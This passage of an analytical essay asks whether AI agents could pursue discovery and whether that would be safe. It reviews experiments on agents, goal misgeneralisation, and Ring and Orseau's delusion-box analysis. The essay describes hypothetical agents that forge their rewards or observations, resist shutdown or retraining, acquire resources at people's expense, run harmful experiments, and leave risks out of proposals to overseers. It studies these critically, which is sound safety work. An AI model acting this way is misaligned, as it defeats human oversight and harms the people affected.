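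Another reply is that reinforcement learning does change a model's weights in response to the results of its actions. But developers usually train a model before they deploy it, so a surprising result during deployment cannot change the model's weights before its next action. This objection would be weaker if developers updated an agent's weights after every experiment. Researchers in continual learning are working on methods for this, and their main difficulty is adding new knowledge without erasing the old.

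Defenders of current agents can also point out that these agents use tools. A coding agent, for example, runs a command, reads the output and changes its plan. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that an agent can interact with its surroundings without learning from them. They cite an experiment in which agents came across the answers to their tasks and mostly ignored them.

### Answers that agents ignored

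In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put a complete solution to each task in three existing sets where the agent could find it. Terminal-Bench consists of varied command-line jobs, and SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software faults to fix. For both, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, agents manage things like emails and calendars through simulated apps. They could get the solution with a command described on the help page as returning the complete solution to the task.

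They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the Chinese model GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning they had fine-tuned on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. Each model attempted every task ten times. The table shows how often the file or command appeared in the agent's context, and how often the agent then did anything with it, such as opening the file.

| Tasks | gpt-oss-120b found / used it | GLM-4.7 found / used it | Command A found / used it |
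|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81% / 37% | 79% / 50% | 80% / 50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98% / 17% | 53% / 6% | 94% / 15% |
| AppWorld | 98% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.3% | 91% / 6% |

With the solutions available, gpt-oss-120b completed 56% of the Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 45%, but in AppWorld it improved only from 41% to 43%.

Engländer and colleagues write that even the best-configured agents usually ignore the solutions they find. This is true of all three models on SWE-Bench and AppWorld. On Terminal-Bench it is true only of gpt-oss-120b, since the other two used the solution in about 63% of the attempts in which they found it.

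Engländer and colleagues checked whether the agents avoided the solutions because they suspected a trap. They had a language model read what two of the agents wrote after finding a solution they didn't use, and it found no case in which the agent suspected a trap. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b usually didn't mention the command. On Terminal-Bench, it mentioned the file in about half of these cases, and nearly always continued with its plan without looking inside.

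A harder objection is that agents may avoid a file labelled "solution" because using it looks like cheating, which developers try to train their models not to do. The agents almost never gave this kind of reason, but what a model writes may leave out some of what influenced it. The best evidence against the objection is that renaming the file barely changed how often gpt-oss-120b used it. When Engländer and colleagues called it "README.md", a name programmers give to files of instructions, the model used it in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench attempts, compared with 37.1% under the old name.

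The agents could use the solutions. When the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to find and run the file, the model did so 95% of the time and completed 82% of the tasks. When a message asked the model, as it found the file, whether anything it had seen might be relevant, use of the file rose from 37% to 53%.

Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer also raised its use of the file on Terminal-Bench, from 11% to 37%. Telling it to investigate every file it found raised that use from 23% to 37%, and raised its success on the ordinary version of Terminal-Bench, which has no solutions to find, from 40% to 44.5%. On SWE-Bench, when it was given a special tool for editing files, it completed more tasks but used the solution in 11% of attempts instead of 17%.

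Training mattered too. A version of Command A fine-tuned only on AppWorld tasks completed 44% of them on a single attempt, compared with 35% for a version trained on a broader range. But over ten attempts, it used the solution at least once on only 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for the broader version. Engländer and colleagues suspect that training examples teach agents to look for particular information and act on it, because commands in those examples nearly always return what the expert expected. They tried three ways of training an agent to notice the unexpected, including removing files partway through a task and putting them back, but none helped.

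If their explanation is right, rewarding agents only for finished tasks could make them worse at noticing discoveries. In 1928 Alexander Fleming was studying staphylococcus bacteria when he noticed that mould had contaminated one of his dishes and that the bacteria near it had died, which led to penicillin. An agent focused on staphylococcus might have recorded the dish as spoiled and started another.

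The study supports Amayuelas and colleagues only indirectly, because it measured whether agents used information, not whether their predictions improved. The models tested all date from 2025, and newer ones may notice more. But a file that contains the answer is much easier to recognise as important than a patch of dead bacteria.

### Who sets the question

An agent that noticed everything could still depend on people to choose its subject. Sakana AI's AI Scientist comes up with research ideas, runs the experiments on a computer and writes the paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that three papers by its second version went to reviewers at a workshop of a major AI conference in 2025. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the system's makers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

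Reviewers' decisions are an unreliable measure of research ability. The AI conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results suggest that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

Even a perfect review would show only that the paper was good, not who chose its subject. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that systems like the AI Scientist make many decisions themselves, such as which candidate idea to examine next. But these systems work within a fixed frame that people supply. To meet the fifth commitment, a system would have to propose its own problem or its own measure of success.

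Genesis, the robot scientist at Chalmers, is designed very differently from a language-model agent. Its model predicts how yeast will behave, its software chooses experiments that should improve the model, and the improved model is kept for the next round. If it works as planned, it should meet the first four commitments. But its builders have fixed its subject and what its model can contain. If Fleming's mould got into one of its vessels, Genesis could not switch to studying it.

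AI companies make larger claims about the research they do on AI itself. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

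OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It sorted what its agents wrote by type of work, using the research organisation Epoch AI's categories, which range from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' writing in August 2026. That share could understate their influence, since choosing a subject takes far fewer words than writing the code to study it. The agents also needed help with the tasks people gave them, with at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

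According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported the same month that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Claude leads a piece of work at level 4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. An AI system identifies the problem itself only at level 5, so Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research while people still chose every problem. Anthropic says that Claude has not reached level 5 in any of the work the company measured.

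Outsiders cannot easily check either company's figures. Anthropic estimated its figure from internal records such as messages between employees. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that their models are capable, so they have little reason to understate their models' autonomy. Their statements that people still choose the problems are therefore probably more reliable than their estimates of how much the models do.

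### Long work on a set question

Agents can now complete very long tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that would take a skilled person "at least" 16 hours. This doesn't mean that the model kept itself busy for that long, and METR supplied the tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom than this. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and had an agent work on each for six days. One question concerned the personas that language models can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for model usage, a separate budget for experiments, and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed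 the results.

They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing equipment, which most of the study's collaborators had not expected. Their first hypotheses also resembled those the human researchers had started with. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, rejected them quickly, and settled on weaker ones.

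The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches in its first 14 hours and rejected them all. It then gave up on building a detector and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Kirgis and colleagues had told both agents to get reviews of their drafts from other AI systems. In fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by qualifying their claims, although they needed a better experiment.

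The agents' spending doesn't show how much they "wanted" an answer. Neither of the first two used even half of its $3,000, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. A person who badly wanted the answer would probably have used the remaining time and money, but Kirgis and colleagues attribute the agents' behavior to a poor grasp of time and resources. A later run fits their explanation. Given the question about detecting changed data, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of that time trying out hypotheses, began to test a candidate solution on a larger scale only after most of the money was gone, and made many of the same mistakes as the other agents.

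Two questions are too few to establish what agents can do in general. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and could compare them with their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not just report failure. Newer models may do better, and the group plans to test several. Still, both reviewers were confident that the papers should be rejected, and the agents' own reviewing program had found many of the same faults.

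An agent's persistence can also come from outside it, so a long total running time can be mistaken for determination. Kirgis and colleagues ran the GPT-5.6 Sol agent in a loop that restarted it whenever it stopped with time and money left. They note that on another test of AI research, people had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

None of these agents could choose its subject, so their long hours are not evidence that they pursue questions of their own. A better experiment would combine the methods of Kirgis and Engländer. Researchers could give an agent an assigned question and a week's budget, and include in its data an unexplained result unrelated to the question. They could then measure how much of the budget the agent spent on the result when nobody had mentioned it, and whether it kept investigating when this slowed its assigned work.

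## Would an agent trained to discover want discovery, and would that be safe?

If an agent spent half its budget on an unexplained result that nobody had mentioned, its trainers still wouldn't know why. It might be trying to explain the result, or it might have learned that odd results often lead to papers that reviewers like. Reward makes some behaviour more common, but agents with quite different goals can behave the same way during training and earn the same reward.

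### Three goals behind one training record

Researchers disagree about which goals training produces. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, collects their predictions. Some expect powerful AI systems to pursue reward for its own sake. Others think that reward "chisels" habits into a system, each suited to a particular context, without becoming the system's aim. A third group thinks a system could end up with almost any long-term goal. According to the essay, all three predictions have the same justification, which is that a system with any of these motives would do what training reinforces.

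Suppose engineers reward an agent whenever a panel of reviewers accepts its result as a discovery. The agent might come to seek discoveries, the reward itself, or the reviewers' approval, which always came with the reward during training. All three goals lead to honest research while the reviewers judge well and the agent can't alter its own score, but they lead to different behaviour when either condition fails.

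| Situation after training | Seeks discoveries | Seeks reward | Seeks approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true result that reviewers will reject | Pursues it | Drops it | Drops it |
| A false result that reviewers will accept | Discards it | Submits it | Submits it |
| Access to the file that holds its score | Leaves it alone | Raises the score | Leaves it alone |
| No more reward, but reviewers still read its work | Carries on | Stops | Carries on pleasing them |

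There may be more candidates than these three. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural guess because it is a simple goal that leads directly to well-rewarded behaviour, but that several related goals also fit this description. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection. An agent that thought about its own motives might change them, and we couldn't tell from its training record in which direction.

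### The mouse and the cheese

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers intended. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues produced it with a simulated mouse in a maze. The mouse received a reward only for reaching a piece of cheese, which was in the top left corner in most training mazes. The researchers then tested the mouse in mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

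The researchers repeated the training with different shares of mazes that had the cheese away from the corner, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With standard training, the mouse learned to navigate new mazes, but it went to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a second game, in which the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent the mistake. In a third, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. After training in mazes with many chests and few keys, it collected more keys than it could use when chests were scarce.

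If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner still finds it in the other 99%. Learning to seek the cheese would add only one percentage point to its success rate, and training rarely reaches the exact optimum, which largely explains why the mouse can keep the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that if the share of mazes with the cheese outside the corner is no larger than the shortfall from optimal performance allowed in training, at least one acceptable policy pursues only the corner. The experiments show that training can find such policies.

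This differs from reward hacking because the mouse's reward was correct in every maze. So even a perfect test for discoveries would not guarantee that the agent wants discoveries if nearly everything that passed the test in training also pleased reviewers or resembled earlier work.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to look for the mazes where the agent does worst compared with what was possible:

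regret = best possible reward − reward obtained.

A mouse that always goes to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and a regret of nearly 1 when it is elsewhere. Training on the mazes with the highest regret therefore focuses on those that expose the wrong goal. In the first game, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The best version worked in all three games even when the proportion was one in 100,000, but it relied on a program that calculated the highest possible score for each maze. When the researchers replaced this calculation with an estimate from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than standard training in the game with keys. The designers of an artificial scientist would also have to estimate the highest possible score, because nobody knows the best discovery that anyone could have made with a given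 laboratory in a given week.

The order of training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small neural networks to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve trained on a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then a second. Brown and Young then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. The agents had never had to choose between goals before, but their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young could assign each object a single score for each agent and use the scores to predict which object in a pair the agent would choose more often, with about 90% accuracy on pairs not used to calculate the scores.

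Agents trained in mazes to pursue one goal and then another kept valuing features of the first. When the two goals shared a feature, as a red cross and a red ring do, the agents valued the shared feature more and the new one much less than they otherwise would have. Similarly, an agent that first learns to please human readers and is later rewarded for discoveries that human readers judge might value approval, the shared feature, more and discovery much less than it otherwise would. This is speculation, since a language model is far larger than these agents' networks and learns from text.

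### The delusion box

An agent might also get what it seeks by deceiving itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent writes the box's program and can make it replace any observation with another. For an agent with a telescope, the box could replace the night sky with any picture.

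Ring and Orseau asked what four ideal agents would do with such a box. The agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and differ only in what they value.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal that arrives with its observations | Sets the signal to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Forges those observations |
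| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can | Mostly leaves the box alone |

The reward-seeking agent will use the box once it is sure enough that the box exists. By Ring and Orseau's calculation, this happens at the latest when its confidence exceeds

1 / (2 − average reward from honest work),

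where the maximum reward is 1. If honest work brings 0.5 on average, the threshold is two thirds. The agent can still receive accurate information about the world, because it has to falsify only the reward.

Each step of delay halves the value the goal-seeking agent places on success. Suppose its goal is to see the results of an experiment that confirms a new law. Honest work would take 20 steps, while forging the results with the box would take two. The forgery is worth 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as much to the agent, so the agent will try it even if it sees only a 1 in 250,000 chance that the box exists.

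The prediction-seeking agent can have the box show it the same picture for ever. It will then predict every observation correctly and learn nothing more about the sky, even though prediction looks like a more scientific aim and the OECD essay proposed it as a natural objective for an AI system.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing this way. Suppose it has narrowed the world down to eight equally likely possibilities, which three yes-or-no observations would tell apart. Each real observation rules out half of the remaining possibilities, leaving four, then two, then one. If the agent instead has the box report "yes" three times, all eight possibilities predict the same reports, so it rules out none. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explained that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating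 the environment". The agent already knows what the box will report, so it learns nothing from the reports.

This is a good argument about the ideal agent, but it depends on that agent's unlimited computing power. A real agent could program the box to show the digits of a number that takes a long time to calculate, and would not know each digit until it appeared. This would be Looks's problem of data that only look random, except that the agent would have built the device itself.

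Engineers also don't know how to guarantee that a trained agent will value knowledge. They can reward information gain, but the agent might come to seek the number that records the gain. It would then be a reward-seeking agent like Ring and Orseau's, with a strong reason to use the delusion box.

### Survival

Ring and Orseau then let the world read and rewrite the agent's code, as it could with any program on a real computer. The reward-seeking agent can now lose its supply of reward if something changes its code. They argue that, in a simplified case, it does best by behaving exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use the box, and they suggest it could do this by hiding, negotiating or "eliminating threats".

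The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to prevent changes to its code, because a changed agent might stop learning. Besides surviving, it must keep making new observations. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the most suitable design for an artificial general intelligence. They mean that it does what its designers asked, which doesn't make it safe for other people. Switching an agent off or retraining it changes its code, so this agent would have a reason to resist both.

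### What Orseau proved

Ring and Orseau call most of their claims "statements" and support them with "arguments" rather than proving them as theorems. Orseau gives proofs in other papers, including *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), which describes an agent that needs no teacher to set its rewards and aims only to explore its whole world. He proved that, for certain ways of weighing the near future against the distant future, the agent's behaviour eventually becomes as good as that of an agent that knew the world from the start. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't have to divide its time between exploring and using what it knows to collect reward, because exploring is its whole task.

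The proof covers only deterministic worlds. Orseau told MIRI that the agent might be vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem in a world with randomness. He, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter solved this problem in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) with a new agent that maximises expected information gain. They proved that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids traps it could never leave.

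The agent's initial hypotheses must include the true world. It considers every world that a program could simulate, which includes any that physicists are likely to propose. Like AIXI, however, it could not run exactly on a computer. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that if the agent has a finite lifetime, a program could keep revising its choice of action until it settled on one that was nearly the best. But nobody could tell when it had settled, so a laboratory would not know when to act on its answer.

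These results also concern the long run. They set no limit on how long the agent takes to learn its world or on what it does to that world along the way.

### A desire for knowledge alone

None of the formulas for knowledge refers to people. An agent that wanted only knowledge would have no reason to pursue harm as an end in itself, but it would have many reasons to do things that cause harm.

One problem is that resources help with learning, so an agent that wants discovery has a reason to acquire them. Suppose an agent has 1,000 days and a laboratory that yields one bit of information a day. It can learn 1,000 bits, or it can spend the first 100 days building nine more laboratories and then learn 10 × 900 = 9,000 bits. The agent will build the laboratories, using land, metal and electricity that people may need. Csaky's proposal to subtract the costs of acting and computing would not prevent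 this, because it counts only costs to the agent and not, for example, the harm to a town that lost its power supply to the laboratories.

Harmful experiments can also be informative. From 1932 to 1972, researchers at the United States Public Health Service observed the course of syphilis in hundreds of Black men in Alabama, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment. The researchers continued the study even though they had consciences and colleagues. An agent that ranked experiments only by information gain would not count the harm to the men against such a study.

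An agent with a very good world model might need fewer harmful experiments, because it could predict their results. But it would have to build that model first, and it would learn most from the experiments whose results it could not yet predict.

Designers could subtract harm from the reward:

total reward = information gain − *λ* × harm,

where *λ* sets how much information would justify a unit of harm. They would then need a measure of harm, which is at least as hard to write as a measure of discovery, and the agent would have a reason to find harms that the measure missed. As with fabricated data, designers would do better to enforce some limits outside the reward, for example by giving the agent no access to patients.

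The knowledge itself can be dangerous even if the research hurts nobody. Krenn and Champion mention the accidental discovery of an easily reproduced bioweapon, or of an algorithm that breaks modern encryption. An agent that wanted only to know such things would have no reason to use them as weapons, but also none to keep them secret.

### Would curiosity protect humanity?

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity would make a powerful AI safer. When he was launching his company xAI, he said that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system were probably less interesting than people, even taken together. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, a critical blog post, quotes him as saying that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but thought this unrealistic, and that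 he expected an AI trying to understand the universe to be "pro-humanity".

Orseau's work gives this argument some support. An agent that cared about learning in the long run would have a reason, even if it wasn't kind, not to destroy a source of information before it had finished learning from it. The 2013 agent similarly avoids traps that would end its learning. People are a continuing source of information because they keep doing new things, which the agent couldn't observe if they were extinct.

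An agent that preserved people because it found them interesting might still treat them badly. Biologists find mice interesting, so they breed, infect and dissect them. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* suggests that a maximally curious AI might be curious about the effects of different methods of torture.

The agent might not need many people either. To estimate what share of humanity would make a given choice, it could ask a random sample. The typical error is at most about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 people and about 0.5 with 10,000, so asking the other eight billion would add very little. An agent interested in every language and life history would want to keep far more people, but information gain alone doesn't guarantee that interest. People would also become boring to the agent once it could predict them well, as coin B did.

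Musk compares Earth with Mars as they are now. A superintelligent agent could also compare humanity with what it could build from the same land and energy, such as a huge particle accelerator or new forms of life designed to surprise it. For Musk's argument to hold, people would have to be more interesting than all of these by the agent's own measure. An agent rewarded for surprise would get the most reward from random static.

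*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* also claims that giving an AI curiosity is essentially as hard as giving it human values. This seems overstated, because the formula for information gain can be written in one line and nobody has written one for human values. But a simple, correct reward doesn't ensure that an agent learns the intended goal, since the mouse had such a reward and still learned to seek the corner.

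The argument also isn't specific to humans, since a purely curious agent might well find other minds as interesting as ours. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, another critical commentary, paraphrases Musk as being satisfied so long as the AIs themselves are conscious and intelligent, though this may be unfair to him.

### A scientist without goals

Another approach is to leave out this drive. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would form theories to explain the data it receives and answer questions with probabilities, but have no goals in the world. They hope to keep most of the scientific benefit of advanced AI while avoiding the risk of losing control of it. Among other uses, they propose that it help researchers build smarter systems more safely, a job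 they consider especially dangerous to give to agents.

A system trained to predict could still start to influence the world. Suppose people ask it whether a drug trial will succeed, and it gives a 10% chance. The trial's funders read this and withdraw, so the trial fails and the prediction looks accurate. If training rewarded accuracy in such cases, the system could learn to give answers that make themselves true.

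Bengio and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this risk. One is to fix a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, so the system gains nothing in training from what people do after reading its answers. Another is to ask it only counterfactual questions, which concern a situation that differs from the real one in some stated way. For example, people might ask how likely the trial would be to succeed if nobody ever saw the answer. The funders' reaction then can't affect which answer is correct.

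### Choosing experiments

Science also requires experiments, and choosing them looks like pursuing a goal. To recommend one, a Scientist AI would have to work out how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty, which is the same calculation a knowledge-seeking agent makes.

The proposal's safeguards suggest the reply that the system can do the calculation to answer someone's question. For example, chemists could describe ten experiments on a brittle plastic and ask how much each would be expected to change the probabilities of the competing theories. The system might answer 0.5 bits for one and 0.1 for each of the others. If its training objective is independent of what happens next, it has no reason to prefer that the chemists run the best experiment, or any experiment. The chemists want to know about the plastic, and they decide whether 0.5 bits is worth the cost and the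 risk.

This reply is convincing when people choose one experiment at a time from a list they can understand. It is less convincing for a self-driving laboratory that automatically runs whichever experiment has the highest figure. Such a laboratory acts as a whole like a knowledge-seeking agent, even if none of its parts has a goal. If its possible actions included buying equipment and the calculation covered enough future steps, the laboratory would acquire resources for the same reason as the agent with ten laboratories.

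Feeding the results back into training could also weaken the first safeguard, because the system's recommendations would determine some of the data on which engineers later trained and scored it. An objective that scored only each prediction on its own would still not reward the system for steering towards data that is easy to predict. But if engineers kept whichever version had the best record, they might end up selecting one that steered towards such data.

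A designer can keep goals out of this process by keeping people in the loop, limiting the list of experiments and looking only one step ahead. Each restriction slows research, and a company racing for results would be tempted to relax them. Bengio and colleagues would also use a Scientist AI as a guardrail for other agents, by having it estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. That could make a laboratory that relaxed the restrictions safer, if the estimates were good and someone had decided how much risk to accept.

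### People as strategic leaders

Krenn and Champion want artificial scientists to have something like curiosity and interest, and imagine systems that explore the universe without human input. But they write that humans will remain "the strategic leaders", who set the overall direction and decide how to allocate resources, because those decisions also depend on ethics and on what societies need.

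Their paper describes this role without showing how people would keep it. Supervision need not be impossibly slow. If a laboratory like Genesis ran 1,000 experiments a day and a person needed ten minutes to check each one, the checks would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight hours each. Far fewer people would be needed if they could approve whole classes of harmless experiments.

Understanding the work may be harder than keeping up with it. Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should, in theory, be more sensitive than existing designs. The physicists could confirm this by calculation, but after half a year of analysis they still could not explain the underlying idea. It is fairly safe not to understand a better detector, but with a new virus or a new way of factoring large numbers, people would need to know what else the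 discovery made possible before deciding whether to continue.

The people deciding whether to approve a project would often have to rely on the artificial scientist to tell them its risks. An agent that cared only about knowledge would have a reason to leave the risks out of its proposal if mentioning them might end the project. A system built as Bengio and colleagues intend should have no such reason, because it would gain nothing from the project's approval.
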